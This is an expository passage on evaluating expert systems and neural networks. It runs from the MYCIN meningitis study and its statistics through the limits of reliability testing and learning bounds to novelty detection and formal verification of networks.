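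In the third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) hid the program's prescriptions among those of human prescribers. The disease was now meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and the task was to choose drugs before anyone had identified the cause. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult patients from the records of a county hospital. The ten had to include viral, fungal, tuberculous and bacterial cases, with at most three viral.

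Each patient's case was summarized in writing up to the point where treatment began. Yu and colleagues ran MYCIN on the summaries without changing the program, and gave the same summaries to five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student. With the treatment the hospital had actually given, this made ten prescriptions for each patient.

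Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, received the summaries and the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. For each patient, the judges were to write down their own choice of drugs, then rate each prescription as equivalent to that choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Yu and colleagues counted the first two ratings as approval.

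| Prescriber | Approvals, out of 80 | Cases approved by most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
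| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, and the 75% that had disappointed its developers now looked respectable. In all three cases where most judges did not approve of its treatment, it had prescribed penicillin alone and many of the judges wanted two drugs. In one of these, a case of meningococcal meningitis, four judges would also have given penicillin alone, and the other four would have added a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism.

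The last column shows why Yu and colleagues used more than one measure. The hospital's doctors never missed a treatable cause, partly because they prescribed several broad-spectrum drugs at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. If the only test had been whether the drugs covered the cause, a program could have passed by prescribing every drug.

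### Choosing the cases

Yu and colleagues chose difficult cases because ten consecutive admissions might have been too much alike to test either MYCIN or the doctors. The 65% figure therefore does not estimate how often MYCIN would have satisfied specialists on ordinary patients. The researchers thought routine cases would have produced more agreement.

An expert system's percentage score depends on the mix of test cases. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, give the example of a system that predicts which firms will go bankrupt, as 2 to 5% of American firms do in a given year. If the test cases have the same proportions, a program that always answers "solvent" scores at least 95% but finds no failing firms. The test therefore needs many more bankruptcies than a random sample would supply, and the developers should report missed bankruptcies and false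 alarms separately.

Past cases can also be misleading because the experts influenced their outcomes. Suppose a bank's expert predicts that a company will fail, the bank withdraws its support, and the company fails. A system that copies the expert's predictions will look accurate on the bank's records, even if the company would have survived with the bank's support.

It also matters whether the developers have used the test cases before. By 1973 the MYCIN team had run about a hundred cases through the program and revised the rules whenever a case exposed a problem. *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping such cases in a library and rerunning them all after every change, because a new rule can interact with old ones and spoil advice that used to be good. This is sensible, but a high score on the library is weak evidence of how the program will perform on new patients, since the developers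 have adjusted the rules until those cases came out right.

When developers have few or no test cases, they can vary one input at a time and ask an expert whether the change in the output makes sense. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that variations on a few cases will cover only a small part of what the system may meet. Developers can also vary the rules. Clancey and Cooper varied the certainty factors attached to MYCIN's rules and found that its advice on the meningitis cases hardly changed. MYCIN's developers concluded that the exact numbers mattered less than the content of the rules.

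### How much can ten cases establish?

Most judges approved MYCIN's prescription in seven of ten cases and the highest-rated specialist's in five. Because both prescribed for the same ten patients, only the cases in which one was approved and the other was not can show a difference between them. The result most favourable to MYCIN would be two such cases, with MYCIN approved in both. If the two prescribers were equally good, each of these cases would be like a coin toss, and two tosses match half the time. A difference of seven to five is therefore no evidence that MYCIN was better.

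MYCIN would have needed six wins and no losses to reach the conventional 5% significance level in this comparison, because six wins give $2\times(1/2)^6\approx0.03$, whereas five give 0.06. Of the nine human prescribers, only the medical student did badly enough to make that possible.

Yu and colleagues used all 800 ratings instead of the majority verdicts, which gives a more sensitive test. Their analysis of variance rejected the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good ($F=3.29$ with 9 and 70 degrees of freedom, $p<0.01$). But the student's score accounts for about half of the variation among the ten totals, so this result does not show that MYCIN beat the specialists. The 70 degrees of freedom imply that the analysis used eight scores for each prescriber, one from each judge, so it indicates whether other judges would have rated these prescriptions similarly and gives no information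 about other patients.

Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. They could hardly have used more, because each judge already had to study ten complicated histories and rate 100 prescriptions. They still wrote that the data demonstrated the program's reliability, but ten patients are too few to support that claim. The study does show fairly well that specialists who did not know the source of the advice found MYCIN's about as acceptable as their colleagues'.

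Twenty cases are not much better. In an example that O'Keefe and O'Leary work through, a system and an expert each sort 20 cases into classes A, B and C, and they agree on 13. That is 65%, but each of them put 13 cases into A, so they would often have agreed by luck. The kappa statistic corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$p_e=0.65\times0.65+0.25\times0.20+0.10\times0.15=0.4875$$

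$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.65-0.4875}{1-0.4875}\approx0.32$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here its standard error is 0.196, so the result is 1.6 standard errors above zero, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. With the same proportions, 30 cases would be enough to reach significance, but that would show only that the system does better than random sorting.

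Correcting for chance also lowers the measured agreement among the MYCIN judges. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, reanalysed the ratings in 1979 and found that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. The judges approved 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated. Two judges approving that share at random would agree about 50% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.18. In 37 of the 800 ratings, judges contradicted themselves, for instance by rejecting a prescription identical to their own, although some may have been reacting to the dose, which they had been told to ignore.

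Letsinger also scored the judges' own prescriptions, using the ratings that other judges had given to identical ones. On this measure, half of the judges did better than every prescriber, including MYCIN. The judges may have had an advantage, because they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing their own.

### Setting the pass mark

The developers set their original target of 90% approval before the third study, in which the judges gave no Stanford specialist more than 62.5%. *The Problem of Evaluation* concludes that human experts should be measured by the same standard before anyone sets a target for the program. O'Keefe and O'Leary add that the target need not be an expert's level, as a system that performs like a good trainee may be useful. They reject the shortcut of letting the expert who supplied the rules approve the system. They also reject the shortcut of giving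 it a professional examination, because examinations test broad basic competence and most expert systems were narrow.

Whatever the target, a test can reject a valid system, which O'Keefe and O'Leary call the builder's risk, or accept an invalid one, which is the user's risk. Suppose a good system is right in 90% of cases and a bad one in 70%. With ten test cases, no pass mark makes both risks small. If the pass mark is eight, the good system fails 7% of the time, but the bad one passes 38% of the time. If the pass mark is ten, the bad system passes only 3% of the time, but the good one fails 65% of the time.

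Which risk matters more depends on the use. A high user's risk was acceptable for XCON, which configured computers for the manufacturer Digital, because the people who previously did the job were unreliable. For medical systems, O'Keefe and O'Leary wanted the user's risk to be virtually zero, but admitted that this was very difficult to show.

The statistical test starts from the assumption that the system is valid. Hilden and Habbema had objected in 1990 that developers should have to prove that a system is good. Their objection is serious when samples are small. Ten cases rarely give enough evidence to reject the assumption, so a developer who tests very little can usually go on assuming that the system is valid.

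### What developers did

Few systems received an evaluation like MYCIN's. Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang (1997), in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, combined two surveys from 1991, one by O'Leary and one by Hamilton, Kelley and Culbert. Verification and validation took 24% of the development effort. Developers mostly compared the system's output with expected results or asked an expert to check it, and 59% had an expert check the rules. 63% reported difficulty determining how much of the system their tests had covered.

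According to the same figures, 75% of the systems were less accurate than expected and 65% were less accurate than the experts. These are respondents' estimates, and users gave such answers more often than developers did. Still, they suggest that MYCIN, which performed well against specialists, was not typical. All the users said that verification and validation were hard, compared with 27% of the developers. However, the survey by Hamilton and colleagues reached almost nobody but developers, so there may have been only a handful of users.

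Sources disagree about which method was the most common. O'Keefe and O'Leary cite O'Leary's survey as evidence that it was test cases, while Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, cites the same survey as evidence that developers relied most on inspection, in which someone reads through the rules. O'Leary ran the survey, so his account probably deserves more weight.

### Which methods find faults?

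Preece collected five studies of how well the methods worked. Two of them, Rushby and Crow's analysis of the backpack program and the trials of COVER, looked for existing errors, and nobody knew how many there were in total. In the other three, researchers planted faults and counted how many each method found.

Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai, in *Comparative evaluation of expert system testing methods*, used a system of 41 rules that diagnosed problems in the manufacture of computer chips. An expert with twelve years' experience had supplied its reasoning, and it did better than another expert with seven. The researchers introduced faults one at a time, some into the specification, some into the design and some into the finished program. They then applied three kinds of method. A static checker compared rules in pairs. Structure-based tests chose cases that would exercise particular parts of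 the program, and function-based tests chose cases from the description of what it should do. Preece summarises the share of faults that each kind found:

| Method | Faults in the specification | Faults in the design | Faults in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static checking | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Structure-based testing | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Function-based testing | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Running cases worked better than static checking at every stage. Preece pointed out that this system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible in industry, and that the checker was of the most basic type. Running cases is also likely to work less well in practice because wrong answers are harder to recognise. A researcher who plants a fault can spot a wrong answer at once because they know how the program behaved without the fault. MYCIN's judges had no such reference, and they disagreed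 about four prescriptions in ten.

Tsai and colleagues rank consistency and completeness checks as cheaper than running test cases, because someone, often a paid expert, has to work out the expected answer to every case. They also count the cost of the faults a method misses, which can be much larger once a system is in use.

At the company SAIC, Miller, Hayes and Mirsky planted faults in two expert systems from the nuclear power industry. Groups of developers and of nuclear specialists then searched for the faults, either by reading the rules or by using a checking tool. The groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults in 18% less time, and raised half as many false alarms. Those who used VERITE, an improved version of COVER, found 59% of the planted faults. Others found 69% with MetaCheck, but it was a simulation of a better tool that did not yet exist.

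The fourth volume of NUREG/CR-6316, the guidance on expert systems for nuclear plants that SAIC wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the electricity industry's research institute, reports this experiment. The experiment gave the guidance some measured evidence, at least for preferring a checker to unaided reading. But it did not include running test cases, so a plant's engineers could not use it to decide how to divide their time between checking rules and testing.

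At the University of Savoie, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet planted faults in three copies of a 207-rule system that diagnosed aerospace equipment, then ran three tools on each copy. The first tool checked for redundancy and conflict and found at least 35% of the faults in every copy. The second checked for gaps and the third generated test cases, and each found at least 27% in every copy. Together the tools found at least 61% in every copy, so up to 39% of the faults in a copy escaped all three. Fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool. These results are the best evidence among the five studies for combining methods.

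Testing did much worse here than in Kirani and colleagues' study, probably in part because the generated cases exercised at most 46% of the rules, a limit the Savoie researchers had set to keep computing time manageable. The two results are hard to combine because the studies used different systems, tools and planted faults.

Preece concluded that the evidence was sparse. He knew of no data on how well formal proof worked, and the systems in the studies were almost all rule-based. No method had proved too weak to be worth using, but nobody could say which combination gave the most assurance for the money. He proposed a much larger study, in which researchers would assemble representative systems of every type, plant realistic faults in them and try every method on each system. He thought realistic faults would be hard to obtain, partly because developers did not want to publicize their failures.

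## How much reliability testing can show

Ten patients were too few to establish how often MYCIN gave good advice, and a larger test could have helped. The most critical systems, however, must fail so rarely that no feasible test can demonstrate it. Two papers made this argument in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* covered complex software in general, while Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* covered programs that control something continuously, such as an aircraft. Neither paper was about AI, but the arithmetic does not depend on how a program is made, so it applies to expert systems and neural networks too.

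US aviation guidance called for fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour in civil airliners, but formally excluded software faults from this figure. Littlewood and Strigini thought the number was reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about $10^8$ hours in 30 years, so at the maximum rate a given system has about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems. They saw no good reason to exempt software from a numerical requirement that applied to everything else in the aircraft.

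### Hours without a failure

A program contains its design faults from the first day. Chance comes in because nobody knows which inputs will arrive, or when. Butler and Finelli assume that each input has the same small probability $p$ of causing a failure. If $K$ inputs arrive per hour, the probability of no failure in $t$ hours is

$$(1-p)^{Kt}\approx e^{-rt},\qquad r=Kp,$$

where $r$ is the failure rate per hour.

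Now suppose that a program runs for $t$ hours without failing. If its true rate were $r$ or higher, the chance of such a clean run would have been at most $e^{-rt}$. The tester can therefore claim a rate below $r$ with confidence

$$C=1-e^{-rt},\qquad\text{which requires}\qquad t=\frac{-\ln(1-C)}{r}.$$

For 99% confidence the numerator is about 4.6, so the test takes $4.6/r$ hours.

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy |
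|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 4,600 | 6 months |
| $10^{-5}$ | 460,000 | 53 years |
| $10^{-7}$ | 46 million | 5,250 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

Even with a thousand copies running side by side, a test would take 525 years to support the aviation figure, and a single failure would lengthen it. Butler and Finelli also allowed for the risk of rejecting a good system. They considered a test to distinguish a system that fails once in $10^{10}$ hours from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5% risk of rejecting the better system (the builder's risk) and a 1% risk of accepting the worse one (the user's risk). With 10,000 copies on test, this would take 342 years on average.

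For a system that acts only in emergencies, the same calculation uses demands instead of hours. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain originally had to fail less than once in $10^4$ demands. Demonstrating this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, recounts that people doubted it could be done. A new analysis of the whole reactor then found that one failure in $10^3$ demands would be good enough, which takes about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure to demonstrate at the same confidence.

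Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If the requirement is at most $10^{-9}$ failures per ten-hour mission, a system that just meets it and receives ten inputs a second would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the first failure would come after an average of 1.3 years of testing. Testing an expert system that gives advice once a day would still be difficult, because those 1.3 years contain about 420 million test cases and someone has to decide whether each answer is right, when MYCIN's judges often disagreed over just 100.

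### What the tester may believe

A confidence of 99% means that a program with a higher failure rate than claimed would have had at least a 99% chance of failing during the test. It does not mean that the claim has a 99% probability of being true. To calculate that probability, one has to state how likely the various failure rates seemed before the test, then use Bayes' theorem to update those estimates with the test results.

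Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer who knows nothing and treats every rate $\lambda$ as equally likely. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, this observer's belief about the rate has the density $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The probability that the program survives another $t$ hours is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t=t_0$ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. It has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, but only a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. For this observer, the probability that the rate is below $r$ is $1-e^{-rt_0}$, which equals the confidence in the previous calculation, so the Bayesian method does not shorten the test.

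Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic. It makes a rate between 0 and 1 failure per hour no more likely than one between 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, and most developers have grounds for expecting better. So they asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. In their most favourable example, the observer had to put that chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test added about four percentage points.

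Their example uses gamma distributions as priors, which spread belief smoothly over all failure rates. With other priors, testing can raise confidence much more. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a program is perfect and a 90% chance that it fails about once in 100 hours. A faulty program would then survive 1,000 hours with probability $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, so a test of that length without failures raises the probability of perfection from 10% to over 99.9%.

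The engineer in this example has to know that a faulty program would fail soon, but evidence from large systems contradicts that. Littlewood and Strigini cite data in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A 1,000-hour test has about one chance in 44,000 of triggering any given one of these faults. Littlewood and Strigini's smooth priors are therefore closer to what was known about complex software, although the engineer's optimism might be justified for a very simple program.

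### Debugging records and good practice

Testers usually correct a program when it fails, and then continue testing. Reliability-growth models fit a curve to the improvement in the times between successive failures, and use it to estimate present and future failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini considered these models accurate in many cases, provided the test inputs resemble those in actual use and the required reliability is modest.

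The models cannot establish very low failure rates because debugging gives diminishing returns. In the test record of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures was 289 time units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures the estimate was 1,054 time units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Testing finds the faults that often cause failures early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find, and removing them improves the program less.

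Butler and Finelli calculated how far this process would have to go. In an earlier NASA experiment, testers had removed six bugs from a program, and its failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these values is

$$\ln p_k=0.2358-1.415\,k,$$

so each correction divides the failure probability by about four. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures in a ten-hour flight means at most $2.8\times10^{-15}$ failures per input. If the line continues that far, the testers have to remove 23 bugs. Waiting for the twenty-third to appear would take about 340,000 years. This is generous to the model, because six points are weak grounds for extending a line by another eleven orders of magnitude. It also assumes that no correction introduces a new fault.

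A developer might instead argue that a program is reliable because the methods used to build it have always worked. Littlewood and Strigini applied the same kind of arithmetic to this argument. If a method has produced an adequate product in all of $n$ attempts, and nothing else is known about its success rate, the probability that it will do so again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten attempts, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of being inadequate. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because the next project may differ from earlier ones in ways nobody knows how to measure, and it takes very long use to establish that the earlier products were ultra-reliable.

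Other branches of engineering can compensate for the limits of testing. The designer of a beam can make it strong enough for twice the expected load and conclude that it will hold under the normal one, because a beam responds smoothly to load. Software has no comparable measure of stress, since a program may fail on one particular combination of harmless-looking events. Mathematical proof helps with some design mistakes, but a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Running several versions side by side would help greatly if they failed independently, but experiments had already cast doubt on that. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining all this evidence would justify somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but would still fall far short of $10^{-9}$.

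Littlewood and Strigini did not deny that ultra-reliable software could exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this because many switches had run for a long time, and nobody could have known it when they were installed. Littlewood and Strigini wanted designers to arrange the wider system so that it did not need such software. British guidance for nuclear plants already took this approach. It did not allow safety analyses to assume that software would fail less than once in $10^4$ demands. Aviation regulators had instead dropped numerical requirements for software and asked for good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the regulators still demanded a very low failure rate but accepted evidence that could not establish it.

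### Eighteen years later

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier work and found its basic message still valid. Faster and cheaper computers had made far more simulated testing possible, so the main doubt was now about the quality of the testing rather than the amount, such as whether the simulated surroundings were realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a planned British reactor had to fail less than once in $10^9$ demands, compared with once in $10^7$ for Sizewell B twenty years earlier. The Sizewell B figure presumably covers the whole protection system, since the requirement for its software was much looser.

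Littlewood and Strigini were most disappointed that, although organisations had used formal methods and recommended practices for years, nobody had collected data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They also rejected some engineers' conclusion that, because nobody can demonstrate $10^{-9}$, the aviation authorities were right to certify software without trying to demonstrate it.

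They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence. A claim about a failure rate is never certain, so an assessor should state both the rate and how likely the claim is to be true. Good development practice, for instance, is evidence that a program may be entirely free of faults, but it gives little direct information about how often a faulty program will fail. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit such as $10^{-4}$, which others had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

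### Testing a trained network

Developers usually test a neural network by counting its errors on held-out data, which are examples they set aside before training the network on the rest. This is necessary because a network with enough weights can fit its training examples perfectly, including their measurement errors, and still do badly on new ones.

If the network makes no errors on $n$ held-out examples, the tester can claim an error rate below $p$ with confidence $1-(1-p)^n$, or about $1-e^{-pn}$, which is the earlier formula with examples in place of hours. Ten thousand examples without an error support a claim that the error rate is below 0.046%, at 99% confidence. If a network handled ten inputs a second in flight and every wrong output caused a catastrophe, showing that it met the limit of $2.8\times10^{-15}$ per input would take $1.7\times10^{15}$ error-free examples at the same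 confidence. A controller can often tolerate an isolated wrong output, so the true limit per input may be much looser. But the tester then has to study the network and the aircraft together over time, which again requires counting flight hours.

The formula also requires each example to be an independent draw from the operational profile, the mix of inputs that the network will meet in use. Suppose the network that detects oil leaks is wrong in 0.1% of warm-weather flights and 20% of very cold ones. If 1% of the test flights are very cold, its measured error rate is about 0.3%. An airline with 10% very cold flights will see errors in about 2.1% of its flights, seven times the measured rate. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a prediction for another. The conversion is easy in this example only because the error rates in both kinds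 of weather are known.

A held-out set also stops being an independent test if developers adjust the network after each test and run the same examples again. The MYCIN team's library of old cases lost its independence in this way. A network that keeps learning in service soon differs from the version that was tested.

Learning theory, which computer scientists developed largely in the 1970s and 1980s, offered guarantees based on the training examples themselves. The simplest version extends the calculation for held-out data. A single network with an error rate above $p$ gets $n$ random examples all right with probability at most $e^{-pn}$. Training, however, selects one network out of $N$ possible ones because it fits the examples, so a bad network has up to $N$ chances to look good. The probability that any bad network fits all the examples is at most $Ne^{-pn}$. To keep this below $\delta$,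 one needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

The leak detector with two hidden units has nine weights and constants. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, there are $2^{288}$ possible networks and $\ln N$ is about 200. With $\delta$ at 1%, guaranteeing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 204,000 training examples, all of which the network must classify correctly. A held-out test would need 4,600 examples. The bound requires $7\times10^{16}$ examples for the flight-control limit.

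More refined bounds replace the count of networks with a measure of how flexibly the network can classify examples, but the number of examples needed still grows with the number of weights and with $1/p$. For networks with far more weights than training examples, such bounds often guarantee only that the error rate is below 100%. Researchers have since found informative bounds for some large networks, but the guaranteed error rates are measured in per cent, many orders of magnitude above what aviation requires. Like held-out tests, these bounds also assume that inputs in use come from the same source as the examples.

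### Inputs unlike the training data

Engineers who cannot ensure that future inputs will resemble the training data can still check each input as it arrives. Christopher Bishop proposed this in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). He described a measure of an input's novelty and related it to the reliability of the network's output, then demonstrated the approach on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines carrying several fluids at once.

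Unfamiliar inputs are risky because of what training minimises. With plenty of examples, the squared error that training reduces is approximately

$$E=\tfrac12\int\big(y(x)-\bar t(x)\big)^2\,p(x)\,dx+\text{noise},$$

where $y(x)$ is the network's output, $\bar t(x)$ is the average correct answer for input $x$, and $p(x)$ is the density of training inputs near $x$. Where $p(x)$ is almost zero, the network can be wildly wrong at almost no cost to $E$. Its output there depends on the shape of the network and the accidents of training.

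A novelty detector therefore estimates $p(x)$. One simple method places a small bell curve on every training input and averages the curves. If temperature and pressure are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and each curve has a width of 0.1, a training example 0.1 away from the new input contributes 61% of its curve's peak height, while one 0.5 away contributes about four millionths. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector warns the operator not to rely on the network. A higher threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms.

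*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with first proposing the use of a model of the input data in this way. A very similar idea had appeared two years earlier in *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* (1992), which estimated densities to recognise kinds of fault that were missing from the training data of a NASA diagnosis system. *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (Smyth, 1993) used Bayes' rule to combine a density model with an ordinary classifier. Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer gives unknown faults a prior probability of 1% and assumes that they could produce any temperature and pressure with equal density, 1. The probability of an unknown fault is then 0.2% where the known data have a density of 5, and 91% where their density is 0.001. The weak point is the assumed density for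 unknown faults, because there are no data from which to estimate it.

Detectors of this kind cannot detect novelty that does not show up in their inputs. If a new grade of oil leaks at temperatures and pressures that used to be normal, the readings match earlier normal ones, and the network misses the leak without warning.

Density thresholds can also fail on inputs with very many components, such as images. Suppose training inputs have 10,000 independent components, each following a standard normal distribution. The density is highest where every component is zero, but a typical training example lies at a squared distance of about 10,000 from that point. Because the log density falls by half the squared distance, it is about 5,000 higher for the all-zero input than for a typical example. A rule that rejects only low-density inputs will therefore accept the all-zero input, although it looks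 like none of the training examples. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, note that a density threshold can even accept inputs from regions where the true probability is zero. One later remedy checks whether the average log density of a batch of inputs is unusually high or unusually low.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, instead monitored the network's hidden units. They recorded the range of values each unit took during training and raised a warning when an input pushed units outside those ranges. Novelty detection remains an open problem, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) still cites Bishop's paper.

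### Two networks under assessment

In 1997, Aston University in Birmingham and Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses the safety and quality of engineering, published early results of a joint project to develop guidelines for assessing neural networks. The guidelines were meant for people trained to assess conventional software. In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues describe the guidelines and two trials of them. The work covers only common types of network used for classification or for estimating a quantity.

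Nabney and colleagues thought assessors could use existing methods to certify the program that trains and runs a neural network, because that program is small and conventional. Only the weights are specific to an application, and people can hardly interpret them, so assessors have to evaluate them statistically. Nabney and colleagues saw this as a possible advantage, because engineers typically argue for a system's safety by limiting its probability of failure. Given the 1993 calculations, the advantage holds only where the permitted probability is fairly large.

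The guidelines cover how developers built a network and how well it performs. Assessors have to treat the training data as part of the program, under the same control as other project documents. Training starts from random weights and can get stuck in a poor solution, so developers should run it several times from different starting points. They should record the random numbers so that others can repeat the result. They should also compare the network with simpler models and, for safety-critical uses, monitor its inputs for novelty, as Bishop had suggested.

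The first trial concerned Questar, a product already in use that analysed recordings of brain activity to detect sleep disorders. It rated the patient's wakefulness every second, whereas specialists did so every 30 seconds, and it analysed a night's recording in ten seconds, compared with about an hour for a specialist. The assessors praised its developers for testing it on 7,200 hand-rated samples and in clinical use. Even if Questar had rated every sample correctly, the samples would have shown only that its error rate was no higher than about 0.06%, at 99% confidence. Samples from the same sleeper also resemble one another, so they provide weaker evidence than independent samples would.

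The assessors found several gaps. The developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project and had not asked doctors how harmful each kind of error would be. The error bars meant to show how uncertain each output was did not work well on new data. Nobody knew how a different make of recorder would affect the results. Most seriously, the network tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and the product had no monitor to detect such data. A doctor could therefore have wrongly concluded from an unfamiliar signal that a patient was awake.

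The second trial concerned a prototype for controlling car engines. Existing controllers looked up the ignition timing and the amount of fuel in tables and interpolated between the entries. Engineers had filled in these tables through laborious experiments. The project aimed to replace the interpolation with a network that gave smoother results. The assessors found the technical work good and the study of error bars particularly thorough, but the performance requirements were incomplete and not ranked by priority. The developers had also assumed that measurement noise was equally large under all conditions, without checking whether it was or how much it mattered.

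Nabney and colleagues concluded that engineers could verify and validate a carefully developed network about as effectively as conventional software. The trials are weak evidence for this because there were only two, one was at an early stage, and Aston itself had developed the engine network, although assessors from Lloyd's Register took part. The trials do show that ordinary assessment can uncover important weaknesses in a network. Most of these were missing requirements and untested assumptions, which had also troubled the developers of expert systems.

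### Bounding the output over a whole region

Nabney and colleagues considered it generally impractical to prove a neural network application correct. One can still prove the narrower claim that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in some region. The basic method is interval arithmetic, which one can do by hand for the leak detector.

Its hidden units compute $\sigma(4T-4P-1)$ and $\sigma(-2T+3P)$ from the rescaled temperature $T$ and pressure $P$. When $T is between 0.85 and 0.95 and $P$ is between 0.15 and 0.25, the first sum ranges from 1.4, at the lowest temperature and highest pressure, to 2.2, at the opposite corner. Since $\sigma$ is an increasing function, the first unit's output lies between 0.80 and 0.90. Similarly, the second unit's output lies between 0.19 and 0.28. The final output is $\sigma(3h_1-2h_2-1)$, so it lies between 0.70 and 0.79. If anything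 above 0.5 counts as a leak, the network classifies all of the infinitely many inputs in that square as leaks. This result doesn't depend on an operational profile, and no amount of testing could establish it with the same certainty.

For larger networks the limits quickly become too wide to be useful, because interval arithmetic treats the units' values as independent. If two hidden units are identical and the output unit gives them weights of 3 and −3, their contributions always cancel. But if each unit's value lies between 0.80 and 0.90, interval arithmetic gives a total anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. This extra width accumulates from layer to layer. Dividing the input region into smaller pieces reduces it, but cutting the range of each of ten inputs into ten parts creates ten billion pieces. In 1993, Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis used linear programming, a standard optimisation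 method, to account for some of the dependencies between units. He applied it to small networks, mainly to extract rules that they provably followed.

Most later networks are easier to verify in one respect, because their hidden units output either zero or the weighted sum of their inputs. Once one knows which units are "on", the network becomes a simple linear formula. A verifier can search through the on-off patterns and use bounds to discard whole groups of them. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University published one such verifier, Reluplex, and used it to prove properties of experimental networks that advised unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 hidden units, which allows $2^{300}$ patterns in principle, and some of the proofs took many hours.

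By 2025, verifiers could handle some image classifiers with millions of weights. They usually proved that no change below a stated size to the pixels of one particular image would alter how the network classified it. They still ran out of time on many problems, especially those that allowed larger changes. In 2026, no one was close to proving how a large language model would behave on every possible prompt.

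Littlewood and Strigini's objection to proofs also applies to proofs about networks. The calculation for the leak detector guarantees that it reports a leak for every temperature and pressure in the square. An engineer still has to establish that oil at those temperatures and pressures is leaking, and that the sensors give the network the true values.

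## Neural networks with broken parts

Held-out tests and interval bounds describe a network whose weights have exactly the values set by training. In the 1980s and 1990s, many researchers expected to run networks on special chips, often analogue ones with an amplifier for each unit, and these amplifiers could fail. Many also believed that such failures would hardly matter. They reasoned that because brains keep working when neurons die, artificial networks, which resemble brains, should also tolerate faults by nature.

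May and Hammerstrom (1988), in *Fault Simulation of a Wafer-Scale Integrated Neural Network*, took for granted that neural networks degrade gracefully, getting a little worse with each fault instead of failing all at once. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, still count intrinsic fault tolerance among the most important features of neural networks.

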